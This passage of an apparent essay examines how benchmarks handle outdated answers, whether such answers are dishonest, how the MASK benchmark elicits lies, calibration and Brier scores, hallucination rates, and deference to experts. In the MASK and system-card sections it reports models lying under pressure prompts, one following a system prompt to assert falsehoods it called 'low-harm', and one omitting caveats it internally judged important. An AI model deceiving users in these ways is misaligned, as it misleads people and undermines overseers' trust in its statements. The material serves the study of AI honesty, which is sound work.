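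*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half the models chose the same option and it differed from the answer key. Among the flagged questions that an automated verifier checked, the key was wrong for 23.8 percent and right for 65.4 percent. Such a disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the source but not enough to justify changing the key.

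### What the remedies cost

A label is much less ambiguous when it states the date it applies to. Niwa and colleagues built JSFactCheckBench from 1,913 claims that eleven models made in reply to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Unless a claim specifies its own time, its label holds for the day the researchers collected the evidence. Annotators could use only pages from 1,397 approved web domains, which exclude two fact-checking sites that might give away the verdict. Two other annotators relabelled 50 claims using the original evidence, and all the labels agreed for 94 percent of them.

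Three people judged each claim, which cost about $7.50 per claim and took 294 hours in total. The date on an answer shows when someone checked it, but not when specialists first accepted it. A tester would also need the date of acceptance to tell whether a model could have learned a new view before its knowledge cutoff, and finding that date takes more research.

The rule for combining the annotators' labels would also need to change for contested science. If one annotator chooses "supported" and two choose "not enough information", the final label is "supported", because only that annotator has cited evidence. This makes sense when the other two missed a page, but it would be a mistake if all three had read the same weak trial and two had rightly found it inconclusive.

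Accepting several answers is an easy way to solve many wording problems. For example, the correct answer in TruthfulQA's key is that nobody knows who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", but the key could also accept that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence. However, accepting more answers also weakens the test. If two of three labels count as correct, random guessing passes two thirds of the time, and if one of the accepted labels is the old verdict, the test can't detect an outdated answer. TruthfulQA also accepts "I have no comment", so a model can pass a question without revealing any view.

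A label could instead record how much experts agree. For P versus NP, the label might be "different, according to 88 percent of researchers polled in 2019, but unproven". Without such a poll, testers would have to grade the evidence. For example, *Calcium supplementation during pregnancy and maternal and offspring bone health* has separate labels for a positive effect, a possible one, no positive effect, too little research and inconclusive research.

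Grading requires skilled people. In *Interpreting systematic reviews*, participants read reviews with the authors' conclusions removed, and only about three in ten identified the most appropriate conclusion. Finer labels also give annotators more to disagree about and make scoring harder, because a judge has to compare degrees of confidence as well as claims.

Scheduled revision is the only one of these remedies that keeps an answer key current, but rechecking all of JSFactCheckBench would cost about $14,000 each time. The researchers could save money by starting with claims about the 21 of its 85 questions whose answers could change within a year, and checking the 18 slower-changing questions less often. They would also have to keep old versions of the key to tell whether a model's score had risen only because the key had changed.

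Automatic revision is cheaper but risky where few answers change. In Vladika and colleagues' full dataset of 13,657 distinct questions, the verdict changed on 512 in more than two decades. A program as unreliable as the one in *When Benchmarks Age* would get about 1,400 answers wrong, far more than the 512 it could correct. It would be safer to let the program suggest changes and have a specialist confirm them.

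Even a careful revision of a dataset may not correct every test that uses its questions. Land and Bikel found errors from older datasets in newer ones, sometimes across many variants of the same question.

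## Whether an outdated answer is dishonest

A model's answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model believes, so far as the model has beliefs. An answer key can show that an answer is out of date, but not whether it was dishonest, because the key contains no information about what the model believes.

### Four models and one question

Suppose four models answer the parent's question about long-term antibiotics. The current view is that the drugs may help a little, and the old view was that there was too little evidence to say whether they help.

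| What the model holds | What it tells the parent | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | Current view | Yes | Yes |
| Current view | Old view | No | No |
| Old view | Old view | No | Yes |
| No settled view | Old view | No | Unclear |

Two models can give a parent the same outdated answer for different reasons. One holds the old view, like a doctor who last read about the subject in 2006 and answers in good faith. The other holds the current view but states the old one, like a doctor who knows the 2019 review and tells parents something else. More recent training text might correct the first model, but it would not help with the second.

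A model with no settled view could honestly answer that it isn't sure. If it flatly answers that nobody knows, it claims more than it believes, though it doesn't contradict any of its beliefs.

A true answer can also be dishonest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post from June 2026, describes the case of a model that asserts something true without believing it. A model would fit this description if it believed the old view on antibiotics but stated the current one to please a user.

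### The argument that some outdated answers are dishonest

The argument has three premises:

- Asserting what one does not believe is dishonest.
- A model that gives the current view under neutral questioning believes it.
- The same model asserts the old view elsewhere.

If all three are true, at least some outdated answers are dishonest. Each of them is open to objections.

People sometimes assert what they don't believe without being dishonest, as when someone writes last year's date in January. Definitions of lying usually exclude such slips by requiring intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B and is made "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe S is true". A model that gives an old answer for no apparent reason may be closer to making a slip. The charge of dishonesty is more convincing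 if something explains why the model departed from its belief, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation.

Claiming that a model believes something takes more evidence than one correct answer. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we might as well call a raccoon's internal state a belief if that helps us predict what the raccoon does. They look for several signs of belief. The model should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and it should accept what that answer implies, so a model that calls a viper a vertebrate should also agree that a viper has a brain. The answer should also change in response to new information. A model can show each of these signs to a greater or lesser degree. The models they tested had only about 100 million weights and answered reworded questions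 consistently less than 70 percent of the time, so they concluded that the models had belief-like qualities to a limited extent. Ren and colleagues later found that larger models pass such consistency checks more often.

A model might give the current view when a parent asks "Do these drugs prevent infections?" and the old view when the parent asks "Is there good evidence for these drugs?" Both questions are neutral, so calling the current view the model's real belief would be arbitrary. It seems more accurate to say that the model has no stable belief on the point.

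It can also be unclear whether the model asserted the old view at all. A request for a page in the style of a 2005 medical handbook calls for the views of that time, and a character in a novel may believe that antibiotics are useless. But a worried parent who writes informally hasn't asked for folklore, and a model that responds with a popular error is presenting it as fact. An answer probably counts as an assertion if a reasonable reader would take it as the model's own claim about the present.

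The argument therefore shows that an outdated answer is dishonest only when three conditions hold: the model gives the current view in response to neutral questions, however they are worded; the user sincerely wants today's answer; and something other than chance leads the model to assert the old view. Tests that ask each question once cannot establish any of these conditions.

### Falsehoods learned by imitation

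Researchers worried about models repeating human errors well before they could distinguish those errors from lies. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. GPT-3 may repeat a superstition because it has learned its training text well, whereas it gets a multiplication wrong because it has learned too little from its training.

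Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Across the whole test, the best model was truthful on 58 percent of questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The choice of questions may explain part of this, since the researchers dropped many that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But the pattern also appeared in another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, where the largest was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

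That trend has since reversed, and Ren and colleagues report that scores on TruthfulQA now rise with scale. But Bang and colleagues consider the test saturated because its questions have entered models' training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory of the test.

An outdated medical verdict can also be an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it likely, but that doesn't settle whether the answer is honest. The model may have absorbed the old verdict as its belief, or it may be reproducing a common way of writing about the subject while giving the current view in other contexts. Lin and colleagues did not try to distinguish these cases, and wrote that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer.

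Bang and colleagues argue that an answer consistent with the training data is not a hallucination, even if the world has since changed. This is a sensible use of the word, but it doesn't determine whether the answer is honest. A model that held the 2019 view on antibiotics but gave the 2006 one would be dishonest, even though its answer was consistent with its training data.

### How MASK tests for lies

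MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tries to establish a model's belief before testing whether the model will contradict it. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.

The tester first asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester then asks two related questions. If the belief is genuine, the answers to these should agree with the earlier ones. If the answers conflict, the tester records "no belief". In a separate conversation, the tester gives the model a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.

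A judge model then identifies the answer each reply commits to. "All scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, while "some people say" does not. The test records a lie if the model's statement under pressure differs from its belief, and records the model as evasive if it avoids committing to an answer. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the final results matched their labels 86.4 percent of the time.

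In the first published results, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). After each answer, Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether the answer was true. Its reports matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases, excluding evasive replies. This is fairly good evidence that the contradictions were not just misread answers.

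Newer models' honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard ranged from about 42 to 96 percent in October 2026. The top score had hardly changed since September 2025, when Scale AI's *MASK* page listed it as 96.13. The June 2026 replication added seven runs on recent models. Most still followed the old pattern, but two were much more honest than their computing power would predict.

Progress has also been uneven within one company's models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 95.4 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower score for that model than for any other Claude model since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to follow a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing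 was faked. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false but described them as "low-harm".

The honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies, so evasion and missing beliefs raise it. A model that is honest in 90 percent of examples and lies in 10 percent would score 90, and so would one that is honest in 60 percent, lies in 10 percent and has no clear belief or answer in the other 30. The forum post *smarter models lie less* criticises the leaderboard for this, and Scale Labs acknowledges that between 25 and 35 percent of responses are evasive or lack a belief. That share could well be higher on obscure medical questions, so a test of outdated beliefs should report each category separately.

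### Using the design on changed views

Nobody appears to have run MASK on questions where experts have changed their minds, and its rules exclude many of them. Ren and colleagues avoid widely debated subjects. They also avoid prompts that mention new evidence, because these could reasonably change what the model believes. The best questions to test are therefore those on which expert opinion reversed well before the model's knowledge cutoff and is now settled.

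The antibiotics question meets these conditions. A test of it could work like this:

1. Ask in several neutral wordings whether trials show that the drugs lower the risk, show that they don't, or are too weak to say. MASK's yes-or-no format has no place for the last of these, which is the old view.
2. Ask related questions, such as whether Cochrane's conclusion has changed since 2006.
3. In a new conversation, give the model a reason to prefer the old view without giving it any evidence. A clinic that dislikes prescribing the drugs might want a leaflet telling parents that nobody knows whether they work.
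4. Compare the leaflet with the earlier answers, and then ask the model outside its role whether the leaflet is accurate.

A model that had consistently given the current view and then stated the outdated one as fact in the leaflet would be lying by MASK's definition. The tester should also try milder changes to the prompt, such as a longer question or a more casual tone. If these alone bring back the old answer, the model probably has no stable belief, and the tester has little reason to suspect a motive.

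Some apparent lies could be due to chance. A model that gives the current answer 80 percent of the time and the old one otherwise, whatever the prompt, will give the current answer three times in a row in 51 percent of tests and so seem to hold a firm belief. In a fifth of those tests, it will then give the old answer under pressure, even though the pressure has no effect. About one test in ten would therefore count as a lie, though the related questions would remove some of these. Repeating the neutral question after the belief check would show how often the old answer turns up without any pressure.

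In 274 of the 1,000 public examples, the prompt supplies the facts, and the test assumes that the model believes them. Those examples can show that a model is willing to mislead, but not which view prevailed in its training.

### Internal uncertainty about conflicting claims

A model that abandons a view when it receives contrary evidence isn't necessarily dishonest, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. In *Confident but Conflicted* (June 2026), Qi and Lerman measured how far models shift in response to such evidence and whether the shifts are associated with the model's internal uncertainty.

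They used 12 health claims in three groups: clearly false ones, overstated ones, and reasonable ones in absolute language. Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o rated each claim on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own position. The researchers showed this back to the model as the view of a source, which ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with evidence that ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomised trial. They measured the response as

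TE = d · (s₁ − s₀) / (a · e)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, and a and e grade the source and the evidence from 1 to 4. The sign d makes TE positive when the model moves towards the opposing claim. Because of the division, a one-point move counts 16 times as much with the weakest source and evidence as with the strongest.

The models' answers mostly changed little on clearly false claims, with average TE between 0.02 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama. Qwen's answer did not change on the claim that vaccines cause autism. On the absolute claims, the averages ranged from 0.14 for Qwen to 0.73 for Llama. The Reddit user with the pilot study shifted Llama by six points on a claim about stretching before exercise, from one end of the scale to the other, which suggests that Llama had no settled view about stretching. The appendix describes this as a move away from the opposing claim,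 but on a seven-point scale a shift that large can only be towards it.

For Qwen and Llama, Qi and Lerman could also read the probabilities that the model gave to the seven ratings just before choosing one. They used the entropy of these probabilities to calculate two measures: the change in entropy after the opposing claim, and the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty. In Llama, larger changes in entropy went with larger shifts (r = 0.19), but the confidence gap did not (r = 0.04). In Qwen, a larger confidence gap went with larger shifts (r = 0.18), while the link with entropy change was not statistically significant (r = 0.12).

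These effects are small. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation, and the difference between Qwen's two figures could easily be due to chance. The data points also come from only 12 claims, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. Qi and Lerman present the results as associations and do not claim that uncertainty causes the shifts.

The probabilities are most useful for identifying a model with no settled view. If a model is almost evenly divided between agreeing and disagreeing, a firm answer misrepresents its state. But the probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer, so a tester could learn much the same thing by asking the question many times. They also may not distinguish a model that sincerely holds the old view from one that is deliberately stating it, since both could put 95 percent of their probability on the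 same rating.

### What other internal evidence could add

To tell those two models apart, a tester needs evidence that a model has the current view when it states the old one. Written reasoning sometimes provides it. Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning about the moon landing is stronger evidence of a mismatch than its answer alone, because the model identified the claim as false and then gave a reason for going along with it. But the model may have been treating the request as a performance, in which case "lie" would be too strong a word. Reasoning that doesn't mention the current view is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

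Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a description in words. In transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its reply. It would be a similar case if a model gave an outdated answer while internally representing the newer finding. Anthropic does not report how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and the tool's descriptions are generated text that could be wrong.

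Simpler detectors look for patterns in the activations that accompany lies. They are still experimental, and EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 competition in which 19 teams tried to build better ones. A detector that works on instructed lies might not work on outdated answers, which may involve no plan to deceive. A more convincing test would be to find a representation of the current view in the model, change it, and see whether the answer changes too, as Cheon tried with a representation of the user's doubts.

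### Recognising a revision without applying all of it

In Zeng and colleagues' test, many models identified a revision but left out part of it. One answer about hepatitis B, for example, gave the lower scarring threshold but still covered only adults. Such an omission can make a model seem to know the new view while stating the old one.

The model has shown that it registered the general direction of the change, but not that it registered the new age limit. If it did not register the limit, its answer does not contradict what it believes. A doctor who has skimmed the new guideline could make the same mistake in good faith. MASK excludes omissions and counts only explicit falsehoods as lies.

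A tester could follow up by asking whether the new rule applies to a 14-year-old. If the model answers no, it has the guideline wrong. If it answers yes, it had the information, but its first answer could still have been careless or too short. To call the omission dishonest, the tester would need evidence that the model left teenagers out to mislead, for example because a clinic had told it to keep down the cost of treating them.

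## Confidence about claims that experts may revise

An honest model can still be overconfident. If it holds the 2006 view on antibiotics, it does less harm by adding that newer trials may contradict that view than by stating it without qualification. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are right. For example, about 70 of every hundred claims it makes with 70 percent confidence should be right. A single claim can't show whether a model is calibrated, because a claim made with 70 percent confidence can turn out right or wrong.

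### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that works for any stated probability. For N claims, let pᵢ be the model's confidence in claim i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the claim turns out right and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A model that is certain and always right scores 0, and one that answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.25.

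Suppose experts accept ten claims and later reverse three of them. A model with a confidence of 0.95 in each claim has a Brier score, where lower is better, of (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725. A model with a confidence of 0.70 in each has a score of (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21. Although the first model favored the correct answer on seven of the ten claims, it would have had a better score, 0.25, with a confidence of 0.50 in each.

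A model can't expect to gain by exaggerating or by false modesty. If a claim has a chance r of standing and the model states p, the expected score is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The model's answer affects only the first part, which is zero when p equals r. When r is 0.7, the second part is 0.21, and overconfidence adds 0.0625 to the first model's score.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Assigning 70 percent confidence to all ten claims is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell a reader which three to doubt. A model with a confidence of 0.8 in the seven claims that hold up and 0.4 in the three that experts revise would have a Brier score of 0.076.

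Ten claims are also too few to judge anyone's confidence. If each claim had only a 15 percent chance of being reversed, three or more would still be reversed about 18 percent of the time, so the example doesn't prove that 0.70 was a better answer than 0.85.

### Truth, acceptance and survival

"Right" in the formula can mean at least three things. A model's percentage could be the chance that a claim is true, the share of experts who accept it, or the chance that the consensus will still stand in, say, ten years. The worked example used the third meaning, since it counted a claim as wrong if experts reversed it.

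A model's confidence in expert conclusions can be well calibrated about whether they are correct but too high as a forecast of whether they will last, because better evidence can replace a conclusion that was correct when it was written. For example, a model might put 95 percent confidence on each conclusion of a hundred reviews from 2006 that, like Cochrane's on antibiotics, found the trials so far too weak to give an answer. If the reviewers judged the trials correctly in 95 cases, the model is well calibrated about truth. But if better trials replace 40 of the conclusions within ten years, only 60 survive, and 95 percent is far too high as a forecast of survival. The reviewers had asked for those trials, so a careful forecaster would have expected some of the conclusions to change.

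The share of experts who accept a claim is a poor substitute for the probability that it is true. A model that gave "88 percent" as its confidence that P and NP differ would correctly report the share of respondents who thought so in Gasarch's 2019 poll, but not the probability that they differ.

A tester therefore has to state in the question which of the three they want and, for survival, over what period. If a verdict has a 2 percent chance of changing each year, it has about a 10 percent chance of changing within five years and a 33 percent chance within twenty. A parent deciding about antibiotics presumably cares most about truth, while a hospital printing a leaflet for years of use also needs to consider survival.

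### How often medical verdicts change

A model with no special knowledge of a claim could start from a base rate, the rate at which similar claims get reversed. In the Cochrane data that Vladika and colleagues collected, this rate depends heavily on how reviews that were never updated are counted. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once, the verdict changed for 512, or about 33 percent. They cite earlier research that found changed conclusions in 20 to 30 percent of Cochrane reviews. Another 12,122 reviews were never updated. If those count as unchanged, the rate is 512 out of 13,657, which is under 4 percent.

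The higher figure probably overstates how often verdicts change, because Cochrane doesn't choose reviews to update at random. It has more reason to revisit a question when new trials have appeared, and new trials are what change verdicts. The lower figure probably understates how often verdicts change, because it counts reviews that nobody has revisited as if they had been rechecked and upheld. These include reviews from 2023, which had hardly had time to go out of date when the researchers collected the data in January 2024.

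Both figures also count all changes of verdict together, but the published totals are enough to separate them by type. Of the 512 earlier verdicts, 237 were "not enough information" and must have changed to "supported" or "refuted". Of the latest verdicts, 160 are "not enough information" and must have replaced a definite one. The remaining 115 questions switched between "supported" and "refuted". These reversals make up 7.5 percent of the questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once and less than 1 percent of all the questions.

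So a model estimating the chance that the next update will contradict a definite finding should use a number much lower than 33 percent. The data suggest that the chance of any change of verdict at the next update lies between that number and 33 percent, since at least 512 of the 2,844 updates to the 1,535 questions, or 18 percent, changed the verdict.

Even a perfect figure for Cochrane would be wrong for many other claims, because its reviewers mostly take up questions that trials haven't settled, not matters that specialists stopped debating long ago. A model that applied the 33 percent rate to everything would be only 67 percent confident that vaccines don't cause autism, which is false balance. If it applied the 4 percent rate instead, it would be 96 percent confident in a verdict based on two small trials. It is better to start from the rate for claims in the same field with similar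 evidence, and adjust from there. Choosing those claims takes judgement, and two sensible people could choose differently and get quite different rates.

### When declining to answer pays

Most users never see a percentage. They see a model answer or decline, and calibration matters here too, because a model has to estimate its chance of being right in order to know when to abstain. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, "I don't know" is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. Answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above

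k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75 percent.

In TempoMed-Bench, the guideline test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4o (May 2024) chose "I don't know" 36.67 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) never did, and GPT-5 (August 2025) did 2.50 percent of the time. The newer models also answered more questions correctly, so the drop in "I don't know" answers does not by itself show more guessing. When unusable replies are excluded, GPT-4o was right on 83 percent of the questions it attempted, GPT-5 on 80 percent and GPT-4.1 on 78 percent.

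Out of every hundred questions, GPT-5 gave the current answer on about 26 more than GPT-4o and a wrong answer on about 9 more. Declining as often as GPT-4o did would be better only if a wrong answer did roughly three times as much harm as a right one did good, which could well be true in medicine. But GPT-4o may have declined many questions that it could have answered. If it had been forced to choose and had matched GPT-4.1's 78 percent, it would have been right on about seven in ten of the questions it declined.

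How often a model abstains doesn't follow its size or general ability either. Qwen2.5-14B chose "I don't know" 31.62 percent of the time, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so 0.46 percent of the time. Developers probably influence that rate a good deal in post-training, when they decide which kinds of answer to reward.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a larger and more current test of whether models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals unpenalised. The hallucination rate is a separate measure:

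hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partially correct one. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a rate of 80 percent, while a model with 40 right, 12 wrong and 48 refusals has a rate of 20 percent, although it gave more wrong answers.

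At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of 46. These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of nearly 70 percent. They also imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 percent correctly and about 5 percent wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers, and the two models would be about level if a wrong answer subtracted half as much as a right answer added.

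Newer models are not always more willing to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy but reports that it had a hallucination rate of 59 percent at maximum effort.

The longer trend is harder to follow because the test questions changed. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test began in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they were right barely more often than they were wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the hallucination rate from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that in October it removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Most models scored lower on the new set,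 so the rise from 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's model got worse.

OpenAI reported a much lower "hallucination rate" for GPT-6 Astra than the 51 percent that Artificial Analysis found. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI's figure changed from 4.2 to 2 percent on the first day. OpenAI said that its corrections gave the best estimate of the model's performance. Its figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Artificial Analysis's, because OpenAI reported a share of all answers, which will be far smaller than a share of failures on deliberately hard questions. But a reader who sees only one of the two figures could be badly misled.

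AA-Omniscience measures guessing, which is related to calibration but isn't the same. It doesn't collect probabilities from models, so it scores a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one. It also doesn't separate outdated answers from other errors.

### Answers that change from day to day

If a model is sure of one answer on Sunday and equally sure of the opposite on Monday, it is overconfident on at least one of those days, whichever answer is right. If it is 95 percent confident both times, its average Brier score is 0.4525. Giving each answer a 50 percent probability would have produced a better score of 0.25.

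*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looked for changes of this kind in 2026. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an October 2026 article on what appears to be the same report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, presumably in the versions available in the middle of that year.

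Full Fact found that many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some chatbots presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Questions about voter identification or asylum support mostly test for outdated facts, so the report is better evidence about unwarranted confidence than about outdated scientific beliefs.

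Models sometimes have good reason to change an answer. In August 2026 Full Fact noted that models had corrected some of their answers after its fact checks appeared, as a system with access to new information should. OpenAI objected that tests through its API don't reproduce what people see in ChatGPT. A tester would need to repeat the question several times on the same day, with search switched off, to tell a sensible update from a random change.

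Models' answers vary somewhat at random even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that measures whether models get simple questions right every time. The leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4 percent in December 2026.

### Summaries that overstate findings

A model can also express too much confidence by making a claim broader than its evidence, even if it uses no confident words. For example, "Antibiotics prevent urinary infections in children" omits the "may" in Cochrane's 2019 conclusion and its restriction to symptomatic infections in children who have already had one. The broader claim sounds more certain, but it deserves less confidence because it can be false in more ways.

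Researchers at Utrecht and Cambridge analysed 4,900 chatbot summaries of scientific papers to measure how often they overgeneralise. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports that some chatbots were nearly five times as likely to do so as human experts. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models did worse than older ones. The study appeared in Royal Society Open Science in the spring of 2025, so its "newer" models are now well over a year and a half old, and the trend may not have continued.

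The multiple may overstate the difference in likelihood, because studies often compare odds instead of probabilities. Odds five times as high would turn a 20 percent chance into about 56 percent, which is less than three times as likely. That would still be a serious distortion, and it matters for outdated beliefs because later research is more likely to overturn a claim that states a finding too broadly.

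Closed-book answers can lose detail in a similar way. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mostly used phrases such as "studies have shown a positive effect" without saying which studies. They suspect that it learned this style in post-training. If an answer doesn't name its sources, a reader can't check whether they are out of date, as they could with a Cochrane review from 2014.

### A calibrated answer about antibiotics

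A good answer to the parent's question would give the direction and likely size of the effect, the children it applies to, the main harm and the date of the evidence. It would also attach a different degree of confidence to each part, because the evidence is not equally strong for all of them. For example:

"Long-term antibiotics probably help a little. A 2019 Cochrane review of 16 studies found that they may lower the risk of another infection with symptoms in children who have already had one, but the benefit may be small. They also make resistant bacteria more likely, so doctors mostly reserve them for children at high risk. I'm fairly confident that there is some benefit on average, but much less sure how large it is. I can't tell whether your child is at high risk, and there may be a newer review I don't know about, so it would be worth asking your doctor about both."

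The answer leaves open only the points that the model has no way to determine. Declining the whole question would leave out a finding that has stood since 2011, and answering "yes, they work" would not show how modest the benefit is.

If the parent asked for numbers, the model would have to say what each one refers to. Cochrane has updated this review three times and changed the verdict once, and at least 18 percent of updates in the wider dataset changed a verdict. It would therefore be defensible to put the chance that the next update still finds a probable benefit at about 80 percent, but 99 percent would need a special reason. The chance that the drugs help at all could reasonably be higher, because a new verdict of "not enough information" would not mean that they don't work.

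This one answer is not enough to show whether the model is well calibrated. A tester would need several hundred such questions and a probability from the model for each, since words like "may" and "probably" have no agreed numerical value. The outcomes should come from reviews published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Otherwise the model could score well because its training data included the revised verdicts.

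## Whether a model should follow expert consensus

The sample answer about antibiotics relied on Cochrane's reviewers. A model could also read the studies and reach its own conclusion, or describe the competing views and let the parent choose. These approaches lead to much the same answer on most questions, but their answers differ when experts are divided or when most experts haven't yet taken new evidence into account.

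### The case for deference

To defer to experts is to accept a claim because they accept it. The argument that a model should normally do this has three premises:

- Specialists as a group are right more often than one judge working alone.
- A model often cannot check the evidence itself.
- A model's mistakes reach very many people.

The classic argument for trusting groups is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If eleven specialists each have a 70 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92 percent of the time. But real specialists read the same journals and learn from the same teachers, so their errors are not independent. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that extra believers add no evidence if they would have followed their leader whether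 the claim was true or false. For example, a hundred doctors who took their view from one flawed review are no more reliable than the review.

Specialists often can't check the evidence themselves either. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to rely on others instead of thinking for oneself. A closed-book model is in a worse position than those physicists because it has no raw data and, as Thelwall found, often fails to recognize retracted papers. Weak evidence can also sway a model, as it did Llama in Qi and Lerman's experiment. With search, though, a model can read every published trial on a question, and it can sometimes rerun the analysis. So this premise holds for only some questions. A model can check a proof from the text alone, but it may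 need unpublished knowledge to judge a laboratory's work.

A model's errors do more harm when it reaches more people, but that alone doesn't favour deference, because a model that repeats a mistaken consensus spreads that mistake just as widely. The third premise supports deference only if the first is true.

### How far deference should go

Adam Elga gives a precise definition of complete deference in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Someone who treats another person as an expert on a claim H satisfies

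P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

A person who defers completely to an expert becomes 80 percent sure of a claim on learning that the expert is 80 percent sure, whatever they thought before. Linda Zagzebski defends a similar kind of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), where the expert's belief replaces a person's own reasons rather than being added to them. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set their own reasons aside has no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence but not the only evidence.

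A simple calculation shows why Zagzebski's view is attractive. Suppose the experts are right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and a model on 80 percent, with independent errors. They will disagree on 26 percent of the questions, and the experts will be right in about 69 percent of those disagreements. A model that always kept its own answer instead of deferring to the experts would lower its accuracy from 90 to 80 percent.

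The result changes if the model can recognise the questions on which it is unusually reliable. If it is 97 percent accurate on those questions and the experts are still 90 percent accurate, the model will be right in about 78 percent of disagreements. Departing from the experts improves accuracy only on questions like these, so a model must be well calibrated to disagree selectively. The calculation also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the experts' errors, which is doubtful because models learn largely from what experts wrote.

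### When specialists are late or misled

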